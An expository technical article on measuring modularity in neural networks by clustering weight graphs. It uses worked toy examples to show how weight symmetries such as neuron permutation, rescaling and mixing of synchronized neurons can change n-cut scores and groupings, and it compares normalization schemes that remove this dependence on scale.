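# Weight symmetries, basis rotations and the measurement of modularity in neural networks

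## How a network is turned into a graph and scored for modularity

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into groups of units that interact strongly within each group and only weakly across groups. Researchers usually measure it by treating the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and applying scores that network science developed for social and biological data. These scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function yet receive different modularity scores. Anyone who wants to treat modularity as a property of what a network computes, rather than of its particular weights, has to account for this difference.

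### Layers, weights and the case for splitting a network

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute the next layer's activations, the network multiplies the current ones by a weight matrix, which has one entry for every pair of a sending and a receiving neuron, and adds a bias, one constant per receiving neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the current activations are $h$, the weight matrix is $W$ and the bias is $b$, the next layer's activations are $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

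The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a vector in an $n$-dimensional space. A basis is a set of $n$ axes for that space, and the vector's coordinates depend on the basis. Describing a layer neuron by neuron means using the basis with one axis per neuron.

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as a process in which researchers first decompose the network into simpler parts, then form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them. This would be far easier in a modular network, because researchers could study one part in isolation without missing much. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that networks naturally divide into the obvious parts supplied by the architecture, such as individual neurons or whole layers.

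Much of the doubt concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks. The standard modularity measures nonetheless use the neuron as their unit.

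### The neuron graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) introduced the construction that most later work starts from. Every neuron with at least one non-zero weight becomes a node, including the input pixels and the output units. An edge connects two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. A symmetric matrix $A$ stores the edge weights, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no edge. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the filter slice that links them.

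The graph's edges have no direction or sign, so a weight of −2 counts the same as a weight of 2. The graph also contains no biases and makes no use of data, which critics of graph scores regard as a serious fault. Neurons in the same layer never connect directly, so a group can have internal edges only if it spans at least two layers.

Some researchers use correlations between activations as edges instead of weights. A 2022 forum post on modularity, *Introduction*, objects that neural networks are not weighted graphs, and that no procedure for turning them into graphs seems "uniquely justified on a deep level". The objection is fair, and much of the trouble with weight symmetries is a precise version of it.

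### Two scores for a partition

Given a graph, one might look for the partition that cuts the least edge weight. This works badly. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains, the cheapest cut often just separates a single node from everything else. The normalized cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by dividing what leaves each group by the group's total connectivity. Let the degree $d_i$ of a node be the sum of its edge weights, let the volume $\mathrm{vol}(X)$ of a group be the sum of its members' degrees, and let $W(X, \bar X)$ be the total edge weight between group $X$ and the rest of the graph. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

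$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

A low value means a modular partition. (Von Luxburg's definition carries an extra factor of 1/2, so numbers from different papers need care.)

As an example, a toy network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. Each input connects to the hidden neuron of the same number with weight 3 and to the other hidden neuron with weight 1. The hidden neurons connect to the outputs in the same way. Suppose the first input, first hidden neuron and first output form one group, and the other three units form a second. The edges between the groups have a total weight of 4, and each group has volume 16, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5. No other division into two groups has a lower n-cut.

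Filan and colleagues also give n-cut a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose we cut every edge in half, leaving each of its two nodes with a stub that carries the edge's full weight. We then pick one of the $k$ groups at random, with equal probability, and pick one of that group's stubs with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that the stub belongs to an edge leaving the group is n-cut divided by $k$, which is 0.25 in the toy network.

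The other common score is modularity in the technical sense, $Q$, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed as a way of choosing the number of groups. The idea behind it, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, puts it, is that a good division has fewer edges between groups than one would expect, which is a stronger demand than having few. Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, extended the formula to graphs with weighted edges:

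$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

Here $m$ is the total edge weight, $c_i$ is the group of node $i$, and $\delta$ equals 1 when two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the expected edge weight between $i$ and $j$ if connections were random but every node kept its degree. $Q$ is 0 when the edge weight within groups equals the amount expected by chance, and it is at most 1. Newman treats values of about 0.3 or more as the usual sign of a good division. In the toy network, three quarters of the edge weight lies within the groups, compared with an expected half, so $Q$ is 0.25.

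Unlike n-cut, $Q$ does not require the researcher to fix the number of groups in advance. It includes a correction for chance, but Silva, Albeshri and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness modularity in complex networks*, point out that $Q$ can still be fairly large for partitions of random networks that have no communities, because a search over many partitions will find some that score well by luck. The chance term also fits neuron graphs poorly, because it spreads edge weight over all pairs of nodes, including pairs in the same layer that could never connect. Both scores therefore need to be compared with scores from suitably randomized networks.

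### Finding the groups

Both scores rate a partition that someone has already proposed. Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation, spectral clustering. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm

1. computes the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$;
2. takes the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, each of which assigns one number to every node;
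3. uses these numbers as $k$ coordinates for each node, and sorts the resulting points into $k$ clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points.

An extreme case shows why this works. If the graph falls into $k$ disconnected pieces, exactly $k$ independent eigenvectors have eigenvalue zero, and each is constant on every piece. All the nodes in a piece then land on the same point, so they are already grouped before k-means runs. Weak edges between the pieces spread each group out slightly.

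Von Luxburg stresses that the method does not guarantee a partition close to the best one, and that on some graphs it finds a far worse one. A published n-cut is therefore an upper bound on the lowest n-cut the graph allows, and part of any difference between two networks' n-cuts could come from the algorithm.

### One measurement in full

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 20 while pruning, which set a growing share of the smallest weights to zero until 90% of all weights were zero. They then built the neuron graph and ran spectral clustering with $k = 12$. Over five training runs without regularization (extra pressure on the weights or activations during training), the networks reached 98.4% accuracy on test images and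 a mean n-cut of 8.88.

This n-cut is hard to interpret without a baseline. Dividing it by 12 gives 0.74, so about three quarters of the edge weight attached to a typical group leads out of it. Twelve groups drawn at random would give about 0.92, and untrained, randomly initialized networks have n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, or roughly 0.86 per group. But pruning alone lowers n-cut, since a graph with few edges is easier to cut, so Filan and colleagues made 50 shuffled copies of each trained network, randomly rearranging the entries within each weight matrix, and clustered the copies too. The copies' n-cuts averaged 9.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each of the five trained networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its own copies.

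A shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, and so the same sparsity, but in a different arrangement. The comparison therefore controls for clusterability due to the distribution of weights alone. Shuffling also changes which neurons are connected, so Filan and colleagues tried shuffling only the non-zero weights. Those copies were more clusterable than the full shuffles, which suggests that the pattern of connections left by pruning contributes to clusterability, but the trained networks were more clusterable still. Neither kind of shuffle preserves the overall size of each neuron's weights. If training leaves some neurons with much larger weights than others, shuffling largely evens this out, so the comparison also reflects that difference.

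Regularization considerably changes the results, which the table gives for pruned MNIST networks. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes their squares.

| Regularization | Mean n-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± s.d.) | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
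| Dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 8.335 | 8.599 ± 0.081 | 3 of 5 |

The L2 networks have the lowest n-cut of the four, but their advantage over their own shuffles is smaller and less reliable than that of the dropout networks. Some L2 networks also had n-cuts near zero, apparently because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. The results also depend on the number of groups, $k$. With $k = 2$, none of the pruned MNIST networks they tested was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles.

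There is some evidence that the effect reflects learning. When the same team trained networks on random images they could not learn to label, the pruned networks' n-cuts matched those of their shuffles. When the team cut the dataset to 3,000 images, which networks without dropout could memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout had lower n-cuts than their shuffles.

The effect is therefore reliable for these MLPs but small, with 74% of edge weight leaving a group instead of 76.5%. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) also found little modularity in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With two clusters, the share of squared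 weight inside clusters was 0.6, where chance gives 0.5.

### One function, many graphs

Researchers compute all of these numbers from a graph that they build directly from the weights. A network with weights and biases $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$. A function-preserving change turns $\theta$ into another setting $\theta'$ with $f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x)$ for every input $x$. The simplest example is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer along with their weights and biases. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) notes that such permutations also leave the training loss and the most popular regularizers unchanged, so ordinary training does not favour any particular ordering.

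A measure meant to describe the function should therefore have an invariant score, one that is the same before and after the change. The change may rename the units, so the partition should be equivariant, meaning that the groups are relabelled exactly as the units are. If neurons 4 and 9 trade places, neuron 9 should now belong to the group that neuron 4 was in, and vice versa.

N-cut meets both requirements for permutations, at least when one uses the truly best partition, but it fails for other changes. In the toy network, we can multiply both weights into the first hidden neuron by 10 and divide both weights out of it by 10. The neuron's activation becomes ten times larger, the next layer scales it back down, and every output stays the same. But the n-cut of the original two groups rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and they are no longer the best partition. The partition with the lowest n-cut,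 0.41, now groups both inputs with the first hidden neuron and both outputs with the second. Comparing with shuffled copies does not automatically fix this, because the rescaling also changes the weights being shuffled.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cut, they normalized each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every step, because otherwise training could lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons without making the network "any more modular in any real sense".

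## Permutations and rescalings in ReLU layers

Making a modularity measure invariant requires knowing which changes to the network should leave it the same. For a layer of ReLU neurons, these include the reordering and rescaling introduced above, where rescaling a neuron multiplies its bias as well as its incoming weights. A short argument shows that these two, alone or combined, are the only linear changes that every ReLU layer allows.

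### Which matrices pass through a ReLU

Let $z = Wx + b$ be a layer's pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLU. Suppose we replace $W$ and $b$ with $MW$ and $Mb$ for some invertible matrix $M$, so that the ReLU receives $Mz$ instead of $z$. The next layer can undo this if there is an invertible matrix $N$ with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Mz) = N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Replacing the next layer's weight matrix $V$ with $VN^{-1}$ cancels the change. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such $M$ the intertwiner group of the activation function and compute it for several functions.

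For the ReLU, we compare the slopes of the $i$-th entry on each side with respect to $z_j$. On the left, the slope is $M_{ij}$ when the $i$-th entry of $Mz$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. On the right, the slope is $N_{ij}$ when $z_j$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Suppose that row $i$ of $M$ has two non-zero entries, $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ik}$. If $z_j$ stays at 1 while $z_k$ moves from a very large positive number to a very large negative one, the $i$-th entry of $Mz$ changes sign, so the slope on the left switches between $M_{ij}$ and 0. But the slope on the right does not depend on $z_k$, which is a contradiction.

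Each row of $M$ therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, and because $M$ is invertible, these entries all lie in different columns. Such a matrix permutes the neurons and rescales each one by a number $c$. If $c$ were negative, setting $z = -1$ would make $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)$ positive while $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ was zero, so $c$ must be positive. Every positive $c$ works, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and $N$ is then equal to $M$. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) calls these matrices positive monomial matrices. They form a group, so their products and inverses are also positive monomial matrices. The group does not include rotations that mix neurons, but these rotations are important in parts of a transformer that have no elementwise nonlinearity.

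Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see how much accuracy they could recover. The network lost considerably less accuracy with random permutations and positive scalings than with random orthogonal matrices.

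The same symmetries explain part of the difference between separately trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start, through a connecting layer that could only permute and rescale neurons. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. An unrestricted linear connecting layer did better, so the neurons of two such networks are not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other.

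### How much freedom this leaves

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, work out the same symmetries for other architectures. In a convolutional layer, the symmetries act on whole channels, because all positions in the image share the same filters. Channels are also the usual choice of nodes for the graph. A residual block adds its input to its output, so the input and output channels must be permuted and scaled in the same way. Only the neurons inside the block can be reordered and rescaled independently. The network's inputs and final outputs can't be reordered or rescaled, because the task fixes what they mean.

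A layer of 128 neurons has 128!, or about $4 \times 10^{215}$, possible orders, but changing the order only relabels the terms in n-cut and $Q$, so their values stay the same. In spectral clustering, only the random starting points of k-means depend on the order.

Rescalings contribute one free positive number per hidden neuron. The MNIST networks that Filan and colleagues clustered have four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which gives 1,024 of these numbers, equal to about 0.25% of the roughly 401,000 weights and biases. But every edge in the neuron graph touches at least one hidden neuron, so rescaling can change every edge weight.

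### A rescaling that changes the groups

The earlier toy network showed that rescaling one neuron can change the best partition. The same six nodes with different weights show how far this can go. The inputs are $x_1, x_2$, the hidden neurons $h_1, h_2$ and the outputs $y_1, y_2$. Both weight matrices are now

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and there are no biases. Each hidden neuron mostly carries information from one input to the output of the same number, so the natural division is by task: $\{x_1, h_1, y_1\}$ against $\{x_2, h_2, y_2\}$. The edges between these groups have a total weight of 2 and each group has volume 6, which gives an n-cut of 2/6 + 2/6 = 0.67. No other two-way division does better. Dividing by layer instead, with $\{x_1, x_2, h_1\}$ against $\{h_2, y_1, y_2\}$, gives 1.00.

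Scaling $h_1$ by 10 changes its edges from the inputs to 10 and 5, and its edges to the outputs to 0.1 and 0.05. The n-cut of the task split rises to 0.83. The layer split now cuts 1.65 of the total edge weight of 18.15, and its n-cut of 0.41 makes it the best division. If we also divide the incoming weights of $h_2$ by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the n-cut of the layer split falls to 0.02.

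| Rescaling | N-cut of task split | N-cut of layer split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.00 | By task |
| $h_1$ by 10 | 0.83 | 0.41 | By layer |
| $h_1$ by 10 and $h_2$ by 1/10 | 0.67 | 0.02 | By layer |

All three networks compute the same outputs for every input. In the last row, the task split returns to exactly its original score, so someone who scored only that partition would see no change. But when the algorithm searches for the best partition, it finds a different one.

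A factor much smaller than 10 is enough to make the layer split better than the task split. If we scale $h_1$ by $c$ and $h_2$ by $1/c$, the task split has an n-cut of 2/3 for every $c$, while the layer split has an n-cut of $2/(c^2+1)$, which is lower once $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Rescaling also changes Newman's $Q$. For the layer split, $Q$ rises from 0 in the original network to 0.49 in the last one, which is well above Newman's guideline of 0.3 and close to 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

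Ordinary gradient descent does little to prevent such lopsided neurons. Deng and colleagues cite earlier results that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the difference between a neuron's squared incoming and outgoing weights constant. An imbalance present at initialization therefore persists. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pushes the two sides towards balance, so the size of the problem depends on how a network was trained. The same problem arose earlier in attempts to measure how flat the loss is around a trained network, because rescaling can make the loss look arbitrarily sharp there without changing the function.

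### Why shuffled copies do not help

Comparing a network with its shuffled copies does not cancel out the effect of rescaling. Rescaling acts on all the weights of one neuron together, but shuffling scatters those weights across different neurons, so the shuffled copies of a rescaled network are not rescaled versions of the original's shuffled copies.

The effect is clearest in a network with no structure for the test to detect. One example has $n$ inputs, $n$ hidden ReLU neurons and $n$ outputs, where $n$ is even and each weight can be either 1 or −1. Every edge in the graph then has weight 1, so each shuffled copy has the same graph as the original network. The best two-way n-cut is 1 for all of them, so the network is no more clusterable than its copies.

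Now suppose we scale half of the hidden neurons by 10 and the other half by 1/10. Grouping the first half with the inputs and the second half with the outputs gives an n-cut of 0.02, by the same formula as in the six-node example. The shuffled copies contain the same mixture of 10s and 0.1s, but at random positions, so a typical hidden neuron has both large and small weights among its incoming and outgoing weights. In a wide layer, the copies' best n-cut therefore stays close to 1. The rescaled network would appear far more clusterable than any of its copies, although it computes the same function as the original network, which showed no clusterability.

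A fair comparison would have to remove the arbitrary scale before shuffling, for example by normalizing each neuron's weights.

### Other activation functions

The extent of a network's weight symmetries depends on its activation function. The table lists the changes to a single hidden neuron, other than permutations, that leave the network's function exactly the same.

| Activation | Exact changes to one neuron | Effect on absolute edge weights |
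|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Scaling by any positive $c$ | Changes them |
| tanh | Change of sign | None |
| Sigmoid | Change of sign, with a correction to the next bias | None |
| GELU | None | None |
| Power $z^d$, with $d \geq 2$ | Scaling by any non-zero $c$, undone by $c^{-d}$ | Changes them |
| SwiGLU | Scaling of the linear branch by any non-zero $c$ | Changes them |

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron leaves the network's function unchanged. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) recounts a 1993 proof that any smooth transformation of the weights which preserves the function of every tanh network is a combination of permutations and sign flips. The neuron graph uses absolute values, so sign flips do not affect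 it, and the standard n-cut for tanh networks is already unaffected by these symmetries.

The sigmoid, a similar curve between 0 and 1, also allows sign flips, because $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-z) = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ and the next layer's bias can absorb the constant 1. Godfrey and colleagues list only permutations for the sigmoid because they require that a matrix alone can undo the change.

GELU, which many transformers use, multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. It looks much like a smoothed ReLU, but Godfrey and colleagues prove that permutations are its only symmetries of this type. They also estimate how far it is from allowing rescaling, by comparing $\mathrm{GELU}(cz)$ with $c\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ for normally distributed inputs. For large $c$ the typical error approaches $0.127c$, about a fifth of the typical size of $c\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$.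 For $c = 1.5$ the same calculation gives a relative error of roughly a tenth, and a factor of 1.5 was enough to change the best partition in the six-node example. So although GELU has no exact rescaling symmetry, a moderate rescaling can change the graph a lot while changing the function fairly little.

SwiGLU, common in recent language models, computes each hidden value as a product of two branches. A neuron with input weight vectors $g$ and $u$ has activation $\mathrm{swish}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$, where $\mathrm{swish}(z) = z\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. Multiplying $u$ by any non-zero $c$, positive or negative, and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The same does not hold for the gate vector $g$, because multiplying the input of swish or GELU by a constant does not multiply the output by that constant. A graph for a SwiGLU network therefore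 needs a correction for the scale of $u$ but not for that of $g$.

### Whether ReLU networks have further symmetries

The commutation argument covers only linear changes to one layer at a time. A more elaborate change, perhaps involving several layers at once, might also preserve the function. Whether one exists depends on whether we want a single rule that works for every setting of the weights, or just different weights that compute the same function as a particular network.

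Deng and colleagues nearly settle which maps on the weights preserve a ReLU network's function at every setting of the weights. They consider quasianalytic maps, which are smooth and determined everywhere by their Taylor series at any one point. They prove that every such function-preserving map consists of a fixed permutation and positive rescalings, where the scaling factors may depend on the weights. The result holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks with at least two channels in every hidden layer. It does not rule out other maps that are not quasianalytic, and it does not cover extra symmetries that only some networks have.

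For particular networks, the main tool is the geometry of the function. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, whose graph folds where the slope changes. A first-layer neuron creates a fold where it switches on or off, which happens along a straight line or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane. A later-layer neuron's fold bends wherever it crosses the fold of an earlier neuron. An observer who sees only the function can use these bends to work out which layer each fold comes from. The position of a first-layer fold then determines that neuron's incoming weights up to scale, and the observer can repeat the process for the next layer.

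Phuong and Lampert used this idea for networks with a single output and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, whose layers never get wider from the input onwards. They constructed networks for which, except in degenerate cases, any other network with the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended it to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width two or more, and removed the exception for degenerate cases. Each of these architectures has an open region of weight settings with no hidden symmetries, meaning none beyond permutation and rescaling.

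These are existence results. They do not show that a typical network is in such a region, and many networks are not. Rolnick and Kording had already shown in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that networks with additional symmetries make up a set of positive measure, so a random choice of weights can produce one. Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- A neuron may never switch on, whatever the input. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect.
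- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active together, so that small changes to the weight between them have no effect.
- A later ReLU may output zero over a whole region and so erase differences that earlier neurons created there.
- The activations of a layer may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The weights that read from this layer can then change in the directions that the activations never use.

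All four matter for modularity because the neuron graph includes these weights at full value. An edge between two neurons that are never active together might join two groups in the graph even though it carries no signal.

To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues computed the functional dimension of randomly initialized networks, which is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the function. Its maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. They treat networks that reach this maximum as having no hidden symmetries. They drew 5,000 networks of each size, with the input dimension equal to the width. At depth 4, the share that reached the maximum was 25% for width 5, 48% for width 10 and 66% for width 15. At depth 6, the shares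 were 1%, 3% and 5%.

Hidden symmetries thus seem to be normal in deep, narrow networks at initialization. The implications are less clear for the networks people want to interpret, which are far wider and have been trained. Greater width reduced hidden symmetries when the input dimension grew with it, but slightly increased them when the input dimension stayed at 5.

Some of the extra freedom comes from superfluous neurons, and pruning the network removes it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) constructs equivalent networks by adding hidden neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, or by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. If we add a neuron with zero outgoing weights to the six-node network, with a weight of 100 from each input, the best split becomes $\{x_1, x_2, h_3\}$ against everything else, with an n-cut of 0.34.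 Deleting the neuron fixes this. But Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks from which no neuron can be removed and which still have continuous families of equivalent weights. Pruning is therefore useful before measuring modularity, but it cannot guarantee that only permutations and rescalings remain.

### Neurons that fire together

So far, two networks have counted as equivalent only if they give the same output on every possible input. Researchers usually care about the inputs that occur in the data, and matching outputs on those is a weaker requirement. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an extra freedom that ReLU layers can have under this weaker requirement. They call two neurons synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs.

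On any training input, the neurons in a synchronized block are either all on, and the ReLU passes their pre-activations $p$ through unchanged, or all off, and it outputs zero. Multiplying the block's incoming weights and biases by an invertible matrix $C$ with no negative entries changes the pre-activations to $Cp$. The entries of $Cp$ are all positive when those of $p$ are, and all negative when those of $p$ are. The neurons switch on and off at the same inputs as before, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(Cp) = C\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$ throughout the training data. Multiplying the outgoing weights by $C^{-1}$ restores the original output.

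Ordinary rescaling is the special case in which $C$ is diagonal. Off-diagonal entries mix neurons. A block of $s$ synchronized neurons generally has $s^2$ free directions instead of $s$, though it has fewer if the neurons' pre-activations are linearly dependent. A layer of 256 neurons could have from 256 free directions, if no two neurons are synchronized, to 65,536, if they all are.

In the six-node network the two hidden neurons are synchronized if all the inputs are positive, as brightness values would be. We can then add twice the first hidden neuron to the second, using

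$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights into $h_2$ become 2.5 and 2, while those into $h_1$ stay the same. The weights from $h_1$ to the outputs become 0 and −1.5, and those from $h_2$ remain 0.5 and 1. For positive inputs, the two outputs are still $1.25x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 1.25x_2$. But the n-cut of the task split rises from 0.67 to 1.17. The division with the lowest n-cut, 0.65, is now $\{h_1, y_2\}$ against the other four nodes. The lowest n-cut has barely changed, but $h_1$ is now grouped with the second output instead of the first. Correcting for scale cannot undo this change, because the new weights into $h_2$ are not a multiple of the old ones.

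Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchronization to be common in real networks. They suggest treating neurons as approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs, in which case mixing them changes the output only slightly. How much this matters in practice depends on how often trained neurons fire on nearly the same inputs. The weights alone are not enough to determine that, so a measure that accounts for the freedom to mix neurons must also use activations on real data.

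## Ways to remove the dependence on scale

To stop rescaling from affecting a modularity score, one can either bring every neuron to a standard scale before building the graph or build the graph from quantities that rescaling does not change. Filan and colleagues took the first approach in one of their experiments, in which they trained networks to have a low n-cut.

### Resetting each neuron's incoming weights

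Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and the n-cut that spectral clustering finds does not. Filan and colleagues instead penalized the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are all close to zero when the graph nearly falls into four pieces. To stop training from lowering this penalty by rescaling alone, they went through the hidden layers from first to last after each training step, and for each neuron they

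1. computed the length $x$ of the vector made up of its incoming weights and bias;
2. multiplied those weights and the bias by $\sqrt{2}/x$;
3. multiplied its outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt{2}$.

Every incoming vector then has length $\sqrt 2$. He initialization, a common way of choosing starting weights for ReLU networks, produces vectors of about this length.

They tested the regularizer on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Each row of the table gives the average over ten networks.

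| Regularizer | Pruning | Mean n-cut | Shuffled copies (mean ± s.d.) | Networks below all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.020 | 10.035 ± 0.030 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the regularizer makes networks more clusterable, in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled copies, with little loss of accuracy. But the relative gain appears only after pruning, where it comes with a loss of almost four percentage points of accuracy. Without pruning, the regularized networks have a higher n-cut than their shuffled copies, so the regularizer seems to have changed the distribution of weights more than their arrangement. The control networks may also have kept their scale from training,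 since the paper describes the reset only as part of applying the regularizer. If so, the reset could account for some of the difference in n-cut between the regularized and control networks.

The same is true of the paper's other measurements, because its general method builds the graph from the trained weights without rescaling them. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method and does not describe normalizing individual neurons.

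Both papers do make one correction for convolutional networks with batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activations and then multiplies them by a learned factor. They include the standardization and the learned factor in the edge weights, so the graph reflects the weights the network effectively applies. However, doubling a channel's learned factor and offset while halving the weights applied to its output still changes the edges without changing the network's function.

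### Different normal forms give different groups

Setting every incoming vector to the same length picks a normal form, which is a single representative of all the networks that rescaling connects. Any rule that always picks the same representative gives an invariant n-cut, and many such rules exist. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) sets the length to 1 instead of $\sqrt 2$ and allows norms other than the Euclidean norm.

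Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, rescale a network's weights to minimise the sum of their squares without changing the network's function. They multiply each hidden neuron's incoming weights by $\sqrt{\text{outgoing norm}/\text{incoming norm}}$ and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, which makes the two norms equal. Balancing one layer disturbs its neighbours, so they cycle through the layers repeatedly. They prove that this converges to a unique result if every hidden neuron has at least one input and one output connection.

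Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, combine these rules into one family. They require $s^{1-\gamma} = t^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is a neuron's incoming norm, $t$ is its outgoing norm, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every incoming norm is 1 at $\gamma = 0$, every outgoing norm is 1 at $\gamma = 1$, and each neuron's two norms are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$.

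The choice can determine which units are grouped together. Suppose we multiply both outgoing weights of $h_2$ in the original six-node network by 9. The network then computes a new function, in which both outputs depend mainly on $h_2$. The incoming norms of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are still equal, at about 1.12, but the outgoing norm of $h_2$ is now nine times that of $h_1$. To balance the network, we multiply the incoming weights of $h_2$ by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3.

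| Normal form | N-cut of task split | Best split | N-cut of best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incoming norms | 0.83 | $\{x_1, x_2, h_1\}$ and $\{h_2, y_1, y_2\}$ | 0.60 |
| Incoming equals outgoing | 0.75 | By task | 0.75 |
| Equal outgoing norms | 0.83 | $\{x_1, x_2, h_2\}$ and $\{h_1, y_1, y_2\}$ | 0.60 |

Equalizing the incoming norms puts all the extra strength of $h_2$ in its outgoing weights, which ties $h_2$ to the outputs. Equalizing the outgoing norms puts that strength in the incoming weights, which ties $h_2$ to the inputs. Balancing divides the strength evenly between the two sets of weights, and the best split is then by task. All three rows describe the same function, and each rule would give its own result regardless of how the network is rescaled.

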